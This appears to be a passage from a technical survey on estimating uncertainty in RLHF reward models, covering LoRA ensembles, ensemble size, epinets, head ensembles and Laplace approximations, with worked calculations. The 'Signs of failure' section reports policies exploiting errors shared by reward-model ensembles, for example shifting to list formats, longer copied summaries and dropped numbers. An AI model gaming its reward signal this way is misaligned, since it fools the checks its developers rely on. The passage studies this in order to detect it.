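Fine-tuned copies of one model can still disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same data with the same settings. In one example, the models' scores for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of preference data and the randomness of training, which usually lasts only a few epochs. But a spread in the scores of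 a single response could come entirely from the arbitrary constants. The choices among 16 summaries are better evidence of real disagreement. Even with shared pretraining, two 3-billion-parameter models made different choices 43% of the time.

### LoRA ensembles

A full ensemble stores and trains K large models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns, the corrected matrix is

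W = W₀ + BA

where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the two small matrices contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A set of such corrections throughout the network is an adapter. In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own adapter and its own head, and all of them use the same frozen weights.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built reward models as LoRA ensembles in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. For a five-member ensemble on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the model contains. One of their formulas averages the members' outputs inside each layer. Taken literally, this would produce a single reward with no spread, so an implementation has to keep the members separate until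 each has produced its own reward.

The members of a LoRA ensemble have even more in common than those of a full ensemble, because each adds only a low-rank update to the same frozen weights. Zhai and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA ensemble did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that its members were too similar. Three things can make the members differ more.

**Initialization.** Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so every member begins as exactly the pretrained model, apart from its head. The random A matters from the first update on. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. A step of ordinary gradient descent with step size η would change W by −ηG. With LoRA, the first step changes only B, and the result is

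BA = −ηGAᵀA

Multiplying by AᵀA removes every part of the update outside the r directions that the rows of A span. Each member therefore starts learning in its own small, random set of directions. The members can still learn similar rewards if most sets of directions are good enough to fit the comparisons.

**Regularization toward the initialization.** *RewardUQ* trains its small heads with a penalty proportional to ‖θₖ − θₖ,init‖², the squared distance between a member's weights and their random starting values. For example, a reward may depend on two features, of which only the first varies in the training data. The data then determines the first weight but has no effect on the second. Ordinary weight decay would pull the second weight towards zero in every member, so their predictions would agree even on inputs where the second feature changes. The penalty in *RewardUQ* leaves that weight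 at its random starting value, which makes the members' predictions differ on those inputs.

The same penalty helps less with adapters. They all start with BA = 0, so the penalty pulls every member back towards the same pretrained backbone, and only the heads keep their differences. In principle, starting B at small random values would give each member a different function to stay close to, but it would also slightly disturb the pretrained model.

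Zhai and colleagues use a diversity term that rewards the ensemble when the rows of its members' A matrices point in different directions. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows, then divide its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) so that larger weights don't increase the term. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41, the highest possible value for two rows, if they are perpendicular.

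Random rows are nearly perpendicular in a large network. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 0.016. The term therefore starts near its maximum, and its main effect must be to stop the A matrices from becoming similar during training. It also acts on weights rather than rewards, so two members can use different directions in weight space and still make the same mistake.

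The way Zhai and colleagues train the members causes a further problem. As written, their loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the members' average reward. If one member scores the preferred response 5 points higher than the other response and a second member scores it 3 points lower, the loss is the same as if both scored it 1 point higher. The second member gets the comparison wrong, but nothing in the loss corrects it as long as the average is right. The members can therefore keep disagreeing about the training data, and their spread no longer separates familiar comparisons from unfamiliar ones as it should. Training each member with a separate loss, as in a full ensemble, avoids this.

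### The evidence on LoRA uncertainty

Zhai and colleagues compared a fully fine-tuned reward model with two five-member LoRA ensembles, one of them trained with the diversity term. They used summaries labelled by a larger reward model and dialogues labelled by humans.

| Base model and data | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, summaries | Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
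| | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B, dialogue | Full fine-tuning | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The ensembles are at least as accurate as the fully fine-tuned model, and clearly more accurate on dialogue. The diversity term makes no difference on summaries. It adds one point on dialogue, but this may be noise because the figures have no error bars.

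The calibration errors are harder to interpret. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2 by the usual comparison of confidence with accuracy. Errors close to 0.5 probably come more from the calculation, which rescales all the score differences so that the largest in the test set corresponds to a probability of 0.99, which means one extreme pair can change every other probability. Even a sound calibration error would test only the average prediction, not the spread.

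The only direct evidence on the spread is a plot of uncertainty during reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy against each LoRA ensemble and tracked the KL divergence from the starting policy. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the divergence reached about 50. After that, it was not much use for telling good outputs from those of an over-optimized policy, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The uncertainty of the ensemble trained with the diversity term rose gradually over the whole range. They take this as a sign that the diverse ensemble is better at detecting unfamiliar outputs.

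The plot shows that the uncertainty grows as the outputs become less familiar, which is a minimum requirement. But each ensemble scored its own policy's outputs, so the two curves describe different texts. The curves are also averages, so they don't show whether the ensemble is more uncertain about the outputs in a batch that it scores less accurately. Finally, the uncertainty is the standard deviation of each response's score across the ensemble, and the loss has no centring term, so part of the rise could come from the members' additive offsets drifting apart on unfamiliar text. A correlation with the true error, or an AUROC for wrong predictions, would have been much more informative.

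### How many members

Most of these ensembles have five members, which is enough for a good average but not for a good variance. As Hahami and colleagues note, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is about

√(2 / (K − 1))

The formula follows from a standard result. If the members' score differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², then (K − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is K − 1 and its variance is 2(K − 1), so its standard deviation divided by its mean is √(2/(K − 1)). Hahami and colleagues give 71% for five members, and the rest of the table follows from the same assumptions. The last column is the chance of ranking two comparisons in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other.

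| Members | Relative error of the variance | 90% range of the estimate if the true variance is 1 | Chance of misranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.05 to 3.00 | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.18 to 2.37 | 26% |
| 10 | 47% | 0.37 to 1.88 | 16% |
| 20 | 32% | 0.53 to 1.59 | 7% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.78 to 1.24 | under 0.1% |

Selecting the most uncertain comparisons makes the noise worse, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose 10,000 comparisons all have the same true variance. For about 500 of them, the variance estimated from a five-member ensemble will be more than 2.37 times the true value. A rule that sends the top 5% to annotators would select exactly these comparisons, even though they are no more uncertain than the rest.

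Coste and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of different sizes and found that four or five members were enough. The policies' outputs were noticeably better with four members than with three, but usually hardly any better with five than with four. In these experiments the ensemble only had to supply a sensible average, a minimum or a modest penalty for disagreement. Ranking thousands of comparisons by their variance is much more demanding, and 20 members is a more reasonable target for that than five.

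Using far more than 42 members is unlikely to help if they all share one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from their results to suggest that thousands of members might be sufficient, but with 42 members the relative error of the variance is already down to 22%, so there is little noise left to remove. The rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 is about what one would expect if extra members only reduced this noise. On that assumption, and with log-normal variances, a rough calculation gives a limit of about 0.37 for an infinitely large ensemble. The calculation treats rank correlations like ordinary ones, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but it suggests that 42 members already provided most of the benefit. The members' disagreement did not track the remaining error at all, which is what shared pretraining would produce.

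### Signs of failure

The most serious failure is unanimous error, because the spread is low exactly where a warning is needed. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for cases of this kind by training policies against five-member ensembles with different pretraining runs, which should be the most diverse kind. They found several:

- The policy for helpful dialogue began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members on their own.
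- The policy for summarizing Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages about twice as long from the original. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- A policy trained to write summaries that are consistent with their source made them shorter and left out numbers. Here, different pretraining runs gave little advantage over shared ones, presumably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

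In each case, the members had learned a weak association and extrapolated it in the same direction, far beyond the training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data.

A rise in the average spread does not rule this out. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy against the mean of five reward models, the variance among the models almost tripled, so the spread did reflect the change in the policy's outputs. The policy could still exploit any errors that all five shared. A simple check is to compare basic statistics of the policy's outputs, such as length, format and the amount of copied text, with the same statistics in the preference data. If one of them has moved far outside its original range while the spread on those outputs is low, people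 should label a sample of the outputs.

Uncentred rewards cause the opposite problem, a large spread among members that agree about which response is better. To detect it, researchers can score several responses to the same prompt with every member and subtract each member's average score for that prompt. If the standard deviation across members falls sharply, most of it came from arbitrary constants in the members' scores. This check is worth repeating on unfamiliar prompts.

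It also helps to compare the spread on the training comparisons with the spread on new ones. If the two are about the same, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights or the training procedure, and the data has done little to reduce it. This is a particular risk for members trained only through their average. Label noise also affects the spread. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the variance among the members started out much higher, even though they had all seen the same flipped labels. Some of this increase is appropriate, since noisy labels leave more doubt about the true reward. But a threshold for "uncertain" chosen on one dataset may be far too low or too high for another with a different level of noise.

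## Epinets and ensembles of small heads

Ranking comparisons by their variance takes an ensemble of about 20 members, and few developers would train and run 20 copies of a model with billions of parameters. If the members share one backbone and differ only in the head, even a hundred of them add only a few percent to the model's size. An ensemble of small heads uses separate networks that each turn the same embedding into a reward. An epinet uses one small network that takes a random vector as an extra input and gives a different reward for each vector. Papers on reward models often call either design an epistemic neural network.

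### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* defines an epistemic neural network (ENN) as a network with an additional input z, the epistemic index, and a reference distribution that generates values of z. In a reward model, the output becomes r(x, y, z), and each value of z picks out one complete reward function. To estimate the uncertainty of a comparison, we draw indices z₁, …, z_M, compute

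dₘ = r(x, y, zₘ) − r(x, y′, zₘ)

for each of them, and take the variance of the probabilities σ(dₘ). Both responses must get the same index. Otherwise the two rewards come from different reward functions, and the arbitrary constants in them don't cancel.

An ordinary ensemble of K models fits this definition if z is the number of a member and each number is equally likely. A single reward model that ignores z also fits it, but its variance is always zero. Fitting the definition therefore doesn't guarantee a good uncertainty estimate, because the quality of the estimate depends on how the output varies with z after training.

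### The epinet

An epinet adds two small networks to an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y, z) = μ(x, y) + g(φ, z) + h(φ, z)

Here μ is the ordinary reward, φ is the embedding of the prompt and response, and z is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers. The network g is trainable and usually starts with outputs close to zero. The network h, called a randomized prior function, has fixed random weights. Osband and two colleagues proposed randomized prior functions for reinforcement learning in 2018.

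The trainable part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of fully connected layers. It takes φ and z, outputs D numbers, and multiplies them by the D entries of z to give a weighted sum. The prior part can be simpler still:

h(φ, z) = α · (p₁(φ)z₁ + … + p_D(φ)z_D)

where p₁, …, p_D are small random networks and α sets their scale. Before training, the variance of the reward over z is then about α² times the sum of the squared pᵢ. With D = 8, as in one of the paper's experiments, this sum has a relative error of roughly 50%, for the same reason that a small ensemble gives a noisy variance. Drawing a thousand indices doesn't reduce this error, but a larger D does, and the paper did find that a larger D improved joint predictions.

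The original work trains classifiers. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry probability replaces the classifier's probabilities, and a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the backbone on both responses of each comparison in the batch, and keep the two embeddings.
2. Draw several indices z. The paper's experiments on photographs used five per step.
3. For each index, compute the rewards of both responses with that index.
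4. Compute −log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)), and average it over the indices and the comparisons.
5. Add a penalty proportional to the squared size of the trainable weights.
6. Update g and, unless they are frozen, the ordinary head and the backbone. Leave h unchanged.

The backbone learns only through μ, because a stop gradient treats φ as a constant wherever it enters g or h. According to the paper, this helps the model generalize to new data more reliably.

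This loss doesn't reward disagreement between indices. It scores each index separately against the same labels. Without h, an output that doesn't depend on z would fit as well as any other, so the spread has to come from h, the fixed part.

### Why a fixed random part preserves doubt

A model with one unknown weight shows the mechanism. Suppose we measure the weight n times, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Each index has a fixed prior value p, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a trainable value v that starts at zero. The estimate for that index is v + p, and training minimizes

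Σᵢ (v + p − yᵢ)² + v²

where y₁, …, yₙ are the measurements and ȳ is their average. The solution is

v + p = (nȳ + p) / (n + 1)

Without any data, v stays at zero and the estimate for each index is its own random value p. After nine measurements, the estimate is 0.9ȳ + 0.1p, which is nearly the same for every index. In a real reward model, the training data covers some directions of the embedding well and others hardly at all. In the well-covered directions, g learns to cancel the random differences that h introduces, but training leaves g mostly unchanged in the others, so the differences remain there.

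However, the fixed prior alone makes the spread shrink too fast. By Bayes' rule, the standard deviation after n measurements should be 1/√(n + 1), but the formula gives 1/(n + 1). All the indices fit the same noisy measurements, so they share the error from the noise. *Epistemic Neural Networks* corrects this by adding separate random noise, with the same variance as the real noise, to the labels for each index. In the example, this gives exactly the right answer, and the paper proves a general version for linear models as D grows.

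| Measurements | Spread with the fixed prior alone | Spread with perturbed labels, equal to the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Preference labels are binary, so the equivalent is to leave out a different random part of the comparisons for each index, much as bootstrapping does in full ensembles. The paper recommends this where label noise is large and varies between inputs. Preference data fits that description. The simulated annotator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, for example, gives the same comparison the same label twice only about 62% of the time. Skipping this step should make an estimator overconfident mainly on comparisons with some data but not much.

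*RewardUQ* penalizes the distance between a head's weights and their random starting values. For a linear head, this is mathematically the same as adding a fixed prior and penalizing the trainable weights. In larger heads the two methods differ, because the distance penalty holds the weights near their starting values, while a prior network keeps a fixed random function in the output however far the trainable weights move.

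Both methods require choosing a scale, α. Far from the training data, α mostly determines the size of the spread, and the labels can't correct it. If α is too small, the heads agree everywhere. If it is too large, training may not cancel the random differences between heads, even on familiar inputs. *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that results were sensitive to α, so it should be tuned with a test of the spread, such as the joint loss or the oracle-labeller test.

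### Early tests on images and text

The main experiment in *Epistemic Neural Networks* added epinets to frozen image classifiers. The trainable part had one hidden layer of 50 units, and D was 30. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers and had fewer parameters than two classifiers. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that epinets kept a large advantage in joint predictions when the images came from a different distribution.

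These results may not hold for preference data. Two people almost always give the same photograph the same label, and the joint test involves predicting ten labels for repeated copies of two photographs. An estimator that treats all uncertainty as epistemic will do well on this test because it predicts that the repeated labels will match. On preference data, the same estimator would wrongly count disagreement between people as missing knowledge.

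*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) was the first to test an epinet on a language model. It used BERT, which has just over 100 million parameters, and eight classification tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. At each step, the procedure looked at 40 random training examples and chose the four whose predictions had the largest variance over z. With half the labels, the model on average matched the accuracy of ordinary training on the full dataset. The same epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the gain came from the selection. Choosing examples whose average prediction was most uncertain failed to match full training on some tasks.

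Ensembles and dropout sampling saved labels too, though they needed more computation. Gleave and Irving, by contrast, failed to save labels with ensembles on summaries. The difference may come from the tasks, because most GLUE questions have a fairly clear answer, while people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. Model size can't explain it, since Gleave and Irving's models were at least as large as BERT. The BERT result is now mainly of historical interest, because it involves a small model and no human preferences between responses.

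### What reward-model papers call an ENN

Recent work on reward models has mostly kept the name ENN but replaced the epinet with an ensemble of small heads. For example, the model of Dwaracherla and colleagues has ten MLP heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a frozen Gemini Nano. The index is the number of a head, and no network takes a random vector as input. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights replaces a separate prior network. *RewardUQ* more accurately classes this design as an MLP head ensemble.

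Dwaracherla and colleagues weakened the penalty in proportion to the number of labels collected, so the random starting weights mattered less as the data grew. They found that results levelled off at around ten heads, though they measured only the quality of the selected responses. Wider layers did not substantially improve results in their tests with a single head.

They also tested the spread directly. After training on 40,000 simulated comparisons, the ten heads had about the same loss as a single head on individual labels, but a much lower loss on joint predictions. A single head is easy to beat on joint predictions because it has no spread and treats repeated labels as independent. The paper presents the result as a sanity check, and it doesn't show how well the heads would do against an ensemble of full models.

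### A hundred heads on a 9-billion-parameter model

The largest design of this kind is that of Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper that reports a large reduction in the number of labels needed, with a simulated annotator. Its backbone is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, one of Google's open-weight language models. On top of it are:

- one head for the point estimate, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units;
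- 100 fixed prior networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units;
- 100 trained difference networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

The index runs from 0 to 100. At z = 0, the reward is the point estimate m(φ). For any other index it is

r(x, y, z) = m(φ) + p_z(φ) + q_z(φ)

where p_z is a prior network and q_z is the difference network paired with it. This brings back the randomized prior functions of the original epinet, but the index still only selects a member of an ensemble.

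For each batch of 64 comparisons, the system first updates the backbone and the point-estimate head with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, without changing the other networks. It then freezes the backbone and updates each difference network separately, with the same loss applied to r(x, y, z). The prior networks never change. The uncertainty of a comparison is the variance of the 100 preference probabilities, so additive constants cancel and no centring penalty is needed.

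A hundred heads are enough to keep the sampling error of the variance small. But the paper doesn't describe perturbing the labels, so the spread between heads probably shrinks too fast where there is some data. We can't check this against the published results, because they measure the quality of the trained policy and don't compare the spread with the reward model's errors.

**Counting the added parameters.** A head with embedding width d and two hidden layers of width w has

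dw + w² + 3w + 1

weights and biases. Asghari and colleagues give the layer widths but not d. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 9,242,164,736 parameters, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), and an embedding width of 3,584 reproduces this total exactly when combined with the model's published layer sizes. With that width, the count is as follows.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Total for 100 | Share of the backbone |
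|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 983,809 | 98 million | 1.1% |
| Difference | 4,721,665 | 472 million | 5.1% |
| Both | 5,705,474 | 571 million | 6.2% |

The paper puts the increase at "well under 5%", but by its own layer widths, the difference networks alone add more than 5%. Even with a width of 3,072, which *Gemma* (2024) gives for the first-generation 7-billion-parameter model, the total would be 5.5%. It would fall below 5% only with a width of less than about 2,700. Perhaps the heads receive a compressed embedding, or one of the published figures is wrong. The discrepancy matters little in practice, since a single extra copy of the backbone would add 100%.

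### What a shared embedding hides

Small heads all compute their rewards from one embedding, so two responses with the same embedding get the same reward from every head. For linear heads, the variance of the score difference is

Var[d] = (φ − φ′)ᵀ Σ (φ − φ′)

where Σ is the covariance of the heads' weights. When φ = φ′, this is zero for any Σ, so adding more heads or increasing the prior scale doesn't help.

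If the backbone barely distinguishes two answers to 21343 × 39414, the heads all give a probability close to 0.5, with almost no spread, just as they do for the two necklaces. The result looks like disagreement between annotators, although the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

The estimate is correct for the heads alone. With a frozen backbone, no number of labels would let a head separate two identical embeddings, so the heads have nothing left to learn about that pair. But a developer deciding what to label wants to know what the whole reward model could learn, including its backbone.

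The same problem can also produce wrong scores with low estimated uncertainty. If an unfamiliar response has an embedding close to those of good responses in the training data, all the heads will give it similarly high scores. This matters most for policies trained against the reward model.

An example from Asghari and colleagues shows how much these uncertainty estimates depend on the backbone. Before any training on comparisons, they sampled 16 answers to a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Since the heads still had random weights, this sensible ranking must have come from the embeddings. A language model's embeddings clearly separate "positive" from "neutral", but they may not separate two long calculations that differ in one digit.

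Developers can test for such blind spots with a few hundred pairs that differ only in the property of interest, such as whether the final answer is correct. They freeze the backbone, train a new head on some of the pairs, and test it on the rest. If the new head does no better than chance, the embedding probably lacks the information in a usable form, and low variance on such pairs is not evidence that the reward estimate is reliable.

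### Better backbones and moving backbones

One reply to this objection is to start from a backbone already tuned for reward modelling. Its embedding should separate good responses from bad ones more clearly than a general language model's. *RewardUQ* supports this. Its fixed-backbone methods, including head ensembles, benefited considerably from starting with Skywork-Reward-V2, a model tuned on about 26 million comparisons.

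This improves the embedding, but the heads' spread still doesn't measure everything the model has learned. In the main experiments of *RewardUQ*, the spread reflects only the roughly 62,000 comparisons the heads trained on. The heads may disagree about responses that the backbone's 26 million comparisons covered well. They will also share any mistake the backbone learned from those comparisons, and tuning may have removed distinctions that rarely mattered in them.

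Another option is to keep updating the backbone, as Asghari and colleagues do. This can repair a blind spot even when two responses start with identical embeddings. The loss on a labelled pair pushes the preferred response's embedding towards a higher reward and the rejected response's towards a lower one. If the backbone can distinguish the two texts, their embeddings start to separate.

A rule that selects the pair with the highest variance for labelling ranks a pair with identical embeddings last, so that pair is unlikely to be labelled. For a multiplication problem, the rule might choose two answers with different formats over two that differ only in the result. The backbone may still learn the distinction from other comparisons, but labelling some randomly chosen pairs as well would be a sensible precaution.

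Updating the backbone also changes the inputs to the prior and difference networks. A difference network that had learned to cancel its prior on a familiar response may no longer do so after that response's embedding changes. Some of the spread could therefore come from recent backbone updates. That part would fade with more updates, but until then it could distort the choice of what to label.

Neither reply covers uncertainty about the backbone's weights. Full models in an ensemble that share pretraining can still have different backbones after fine-tuning, whereas small heads all share one fine-tuned backbone. Dwaracherla and colleagues name the restriction to heads as a limitation, and Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty "deeper in reward models" as future work.

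The original epinet offers a partial way around the shared embedding. It can take inputs from any layer of the backbone, and the version for photographs included 30 small random networks that took the image itself as input. The prior could therefore still give different outputs for two images with the same embedding. The BERT version left these networks out and used only the last hidden layer. A text version could apply small random networks to the words of the response, but the trainable part would need the same inputs. Otherwise it couldn't cancel the random differences on familiar responses, and some of the spread would remain however many labels people supplied.

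## Laplace approximations and dropout: uncertainty from one trained model

When the heads are linear, the uncertainty of a comparison depends on the heads only through Σ, the covariance of their weights. Σ can be estimated from a sample of a hundred heads, but one trained head is enough to get a version of it. A last-layer Laplace approximation calculates Σ from the curvature of the loss, while dropout sampling produces it by switching off random units. The two methods can give completely different results for which comparisons lack data.

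### From a trained head to a distribution

Suppose the backbone stays fixed and the reward is wᵀφ(x, y), where φ is the embedding and w is the head's weight vector. For training comparison i, let δᵢ = φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻ be the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the observed label has probability pᵢ = σ(wᵀδᵢ), so the loss depends on the embeddings only through δᵢ.

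The prior, which describes w before any labels arrive, is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels to give the posterior. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

L(w) = Σᵢ −log σ(wᵀδᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is the usual loss plus weight decay. The trained weights ŵ minimize it, so they are also the most probable weights, or the mode of the posterior. Ordinary training ends here. The Laplace approximation also needs to know how steeply L rises around ŵ. The first derivative,

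−Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)δᵢ + λw

is zero at ŵ. Differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ + λI

Close to ŵ, L(w) is approximately L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian, so the posterior is approximately a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The uncertainty of a single score is then

u(x, y) = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

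and the uncertainty of a comparison is

u(x, y, y′) = √((φ − φ′)ᵀH⁻¹(φ − φ′))

Multiplying the second quantity by p(1 − p) gives the approximate standard deviation of the preference probability. When many training comparisons differ in some direction, L is steep in that direction and the uncertainty is small. The uncertainty stays large in directions where the training pairs hardly differ, because L is nearly flat there.

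This variance has no sampling error, unlike a variance estimated from five or twenty ensemble members. A linear head also suits the method because L has a single minimum and H is always invertible. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that the Hessian of a whole network may not define a valid Gaussian and that its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Their head has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries. For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, H would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

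Restricting the approximation to the head leaves out many trained weights. In the language-model experiment where Cercola and colleagues used the estimate to choose comparisons for labelling, training also changed about 6 million weights in the last two layers, and the approximation treats all of them as known exactly. It also has the same limitation as small heads that share an embedding.

The prior matters most where data is missing. In a direction that no training comparison covers, the uncertainty is 1/√λ for each unit of embedding difference. *RewardUQ* searched values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1, which give uncertainties from 32 down to 3.2. So λ plays the same role as the prior scale α in an epinet.

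Implementations can easily get λ wrong, because training code usually averages the loss over the n comparisons while H contains a sum. If training minimizes the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², the matching prior term in H is nλI. The formulas in *RewardUQ* combine the average loss with λI. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, following them literally makes the prior term in H 0.01I instead of 620I, which makes the uncertainty in unseen directions about 249 times too large. The error is much smaller in well-covered directions, so rescaling all the uncertainties by a single factor can't fix it.

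### Leaving out the curvature weights

Each comparison enters H with a weight of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 when the model scores the two responses equally and only 0.0099 when it gives one of them a 0.99 probability of being preferred. Lopsided comparisons get less weight because their labels provide little information about the exact score difference. Annotators choose the better response 99% of the time if it leads by 4.6 points and 99.75% of the time if it leads by 6 points, so a hundred labels can hardly distinguish the two leads.

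These weights are inconvenient when labels arrive one at a time. Every new label changes ŵ, which changes every pᵢ, so the whole sum needs recomputing. *RewardUQ* therefore follows Das and colleagues, who proposed leaving the weights out. A new comparison with difference δ then simply adds δδᵀ to H, and a standard identity updates the inverse directly:

H⁻¹ → H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹δδᵀH⁻¹) / (1 + δᵀH⁻¹δ)

The comparison's variance falls from v before the update to v/(1 + v) afterwards. The update doesn't depend on which response the annotator prefers, so a selection rule can add each pair to H as soon as it picks it and avoid choosing near-duplicates in the same batch.

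The drawback is that H overstates how much information the labels provide. To show by how much, we can take three directions in the embedding, each covered by 100 comparisons with a difference of length 1, and ignore the small prior term.

| Predicted probability | Weight of each comparison | Uncertainty with weights | Uncertainty without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
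| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

Converted to probabilities, the weighted version's uncertainties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which match √(p(1 − p)/100), the standard error of a frequency estimated from 100 labels. The unweighted version's uncertainties are too small by a factor of 2 in the first row and 10 in the last. Doubling them would correct most of the error if every prediction were near 0.5, but no single factor works for all three rows.

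Leaving out the weights also exaggerates how much the next label reduces uncertainty. For a comparison with a variance of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.5, the unweighted update cuts the variance to 0.5, while the correctly weighted update cuts it only to 0.8.

A reasonable compromise is to recompute the weighted H each time the head is retrained and use quick updates, with the current weights, for labels that arrive between retrainings. This works only while the backbone stays fixed, because changing it makes all the stored embeddings out of date, whether or not H is weighted.

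### A nearly settled comparison with two uncertain scores

For example, suppose a head has two inputs and H = diag(9, 1). The training data constrains the first weight fairly well and the second much less. The inverse of H is diag(1/9, 1).

Two responses to the same prompt have the embeddings (3, 5) and (2, 5). Their score uncertainties are

√(9/9 + 25) = 5.10 and √(4/9 + 25) = 5.04

Both scores look very uncertain, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second coordinate, which is 5 for both responses. The weight on that coordinate shifts both scores equally, whatever its true value. The difference between the embeddings is (1, 0), so the uncertainty of the comparison is √(1/9) = 0.33.

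Suppose the trained weights are (2, 0). The first response then scores 2 points higher than the second and has a 0.88 probability of being preferred. With bounds one standard deviation either side of the score difference, this probability lies between 0.84 and 0.91. *RewardUQ* instead forms its bounds by adding the two responses' score uncertainties. The sum is 10.14 points, so the probability interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.999995.

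Now consider a second pair, with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, 0). They differ by (0, 1), so the pair's comparison uncertainty is 1, three times that of the first pair. But its two score uncertainties are 1 and 0, which sum to only 1. Picking the pair with the widest bounds would therefore send the first pair to annotators. With the unweighted update, labelling that pair would lower its comparison uncertainty from 0.33 to 0.32, while labelling the second pair would lower its comparison uncertainty from 1 to 0.71.

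The problem is likely to be common in real embeddings. Some directions presumably describe the prompt, such as its topic or language, and have nearly the same value for every response to it. The embedding differences in those directions are close to zero, so comparisons add almost nothing to H there, however many of them people label. This alone can keep a score's uncertainty large. Subtracting the embeddings before applying H⁻¹ solves the problem and requires no extra model runs.

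### Laplace on LoRA weights

The same method can cover more of the network than the head. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to the weights of a LoRA adapter after training a reward model in the usual way. The reward is not linear in these weights, so they use a linear approximation around the trained values θ̂:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + g(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

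Here g(x, y) is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the reward with respect to each adapter weight. If the adapter weights have covariance Σ, the variance of the score is gᵀΣg. The last-layer formula is the special case in which θ contains only the head's weights, because the derivative of wᵀφ with respect to w is φ. For a comparison, the variance to use is (g − g′)ᵀΣ(g − g′), for the same reason as before.

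In principle, this version can detect some uncertainty that last-layer methods miss, because the gradient depends on activations throughout the network and two responses with the same final embedding can have different gradients. However, an adapter with a million weights would have a Hessian with 10¹² entries, so large models need a compressed approximation of it. The linear approximation also holds only near θ̂, so the method can't represent a quite different solution that fits the data equally well.

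Yang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated annotator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels. Next, they sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The small reward model picked the best of n responses, with or without a penalty for uncertainty, and the simulated annotator scored the picks.

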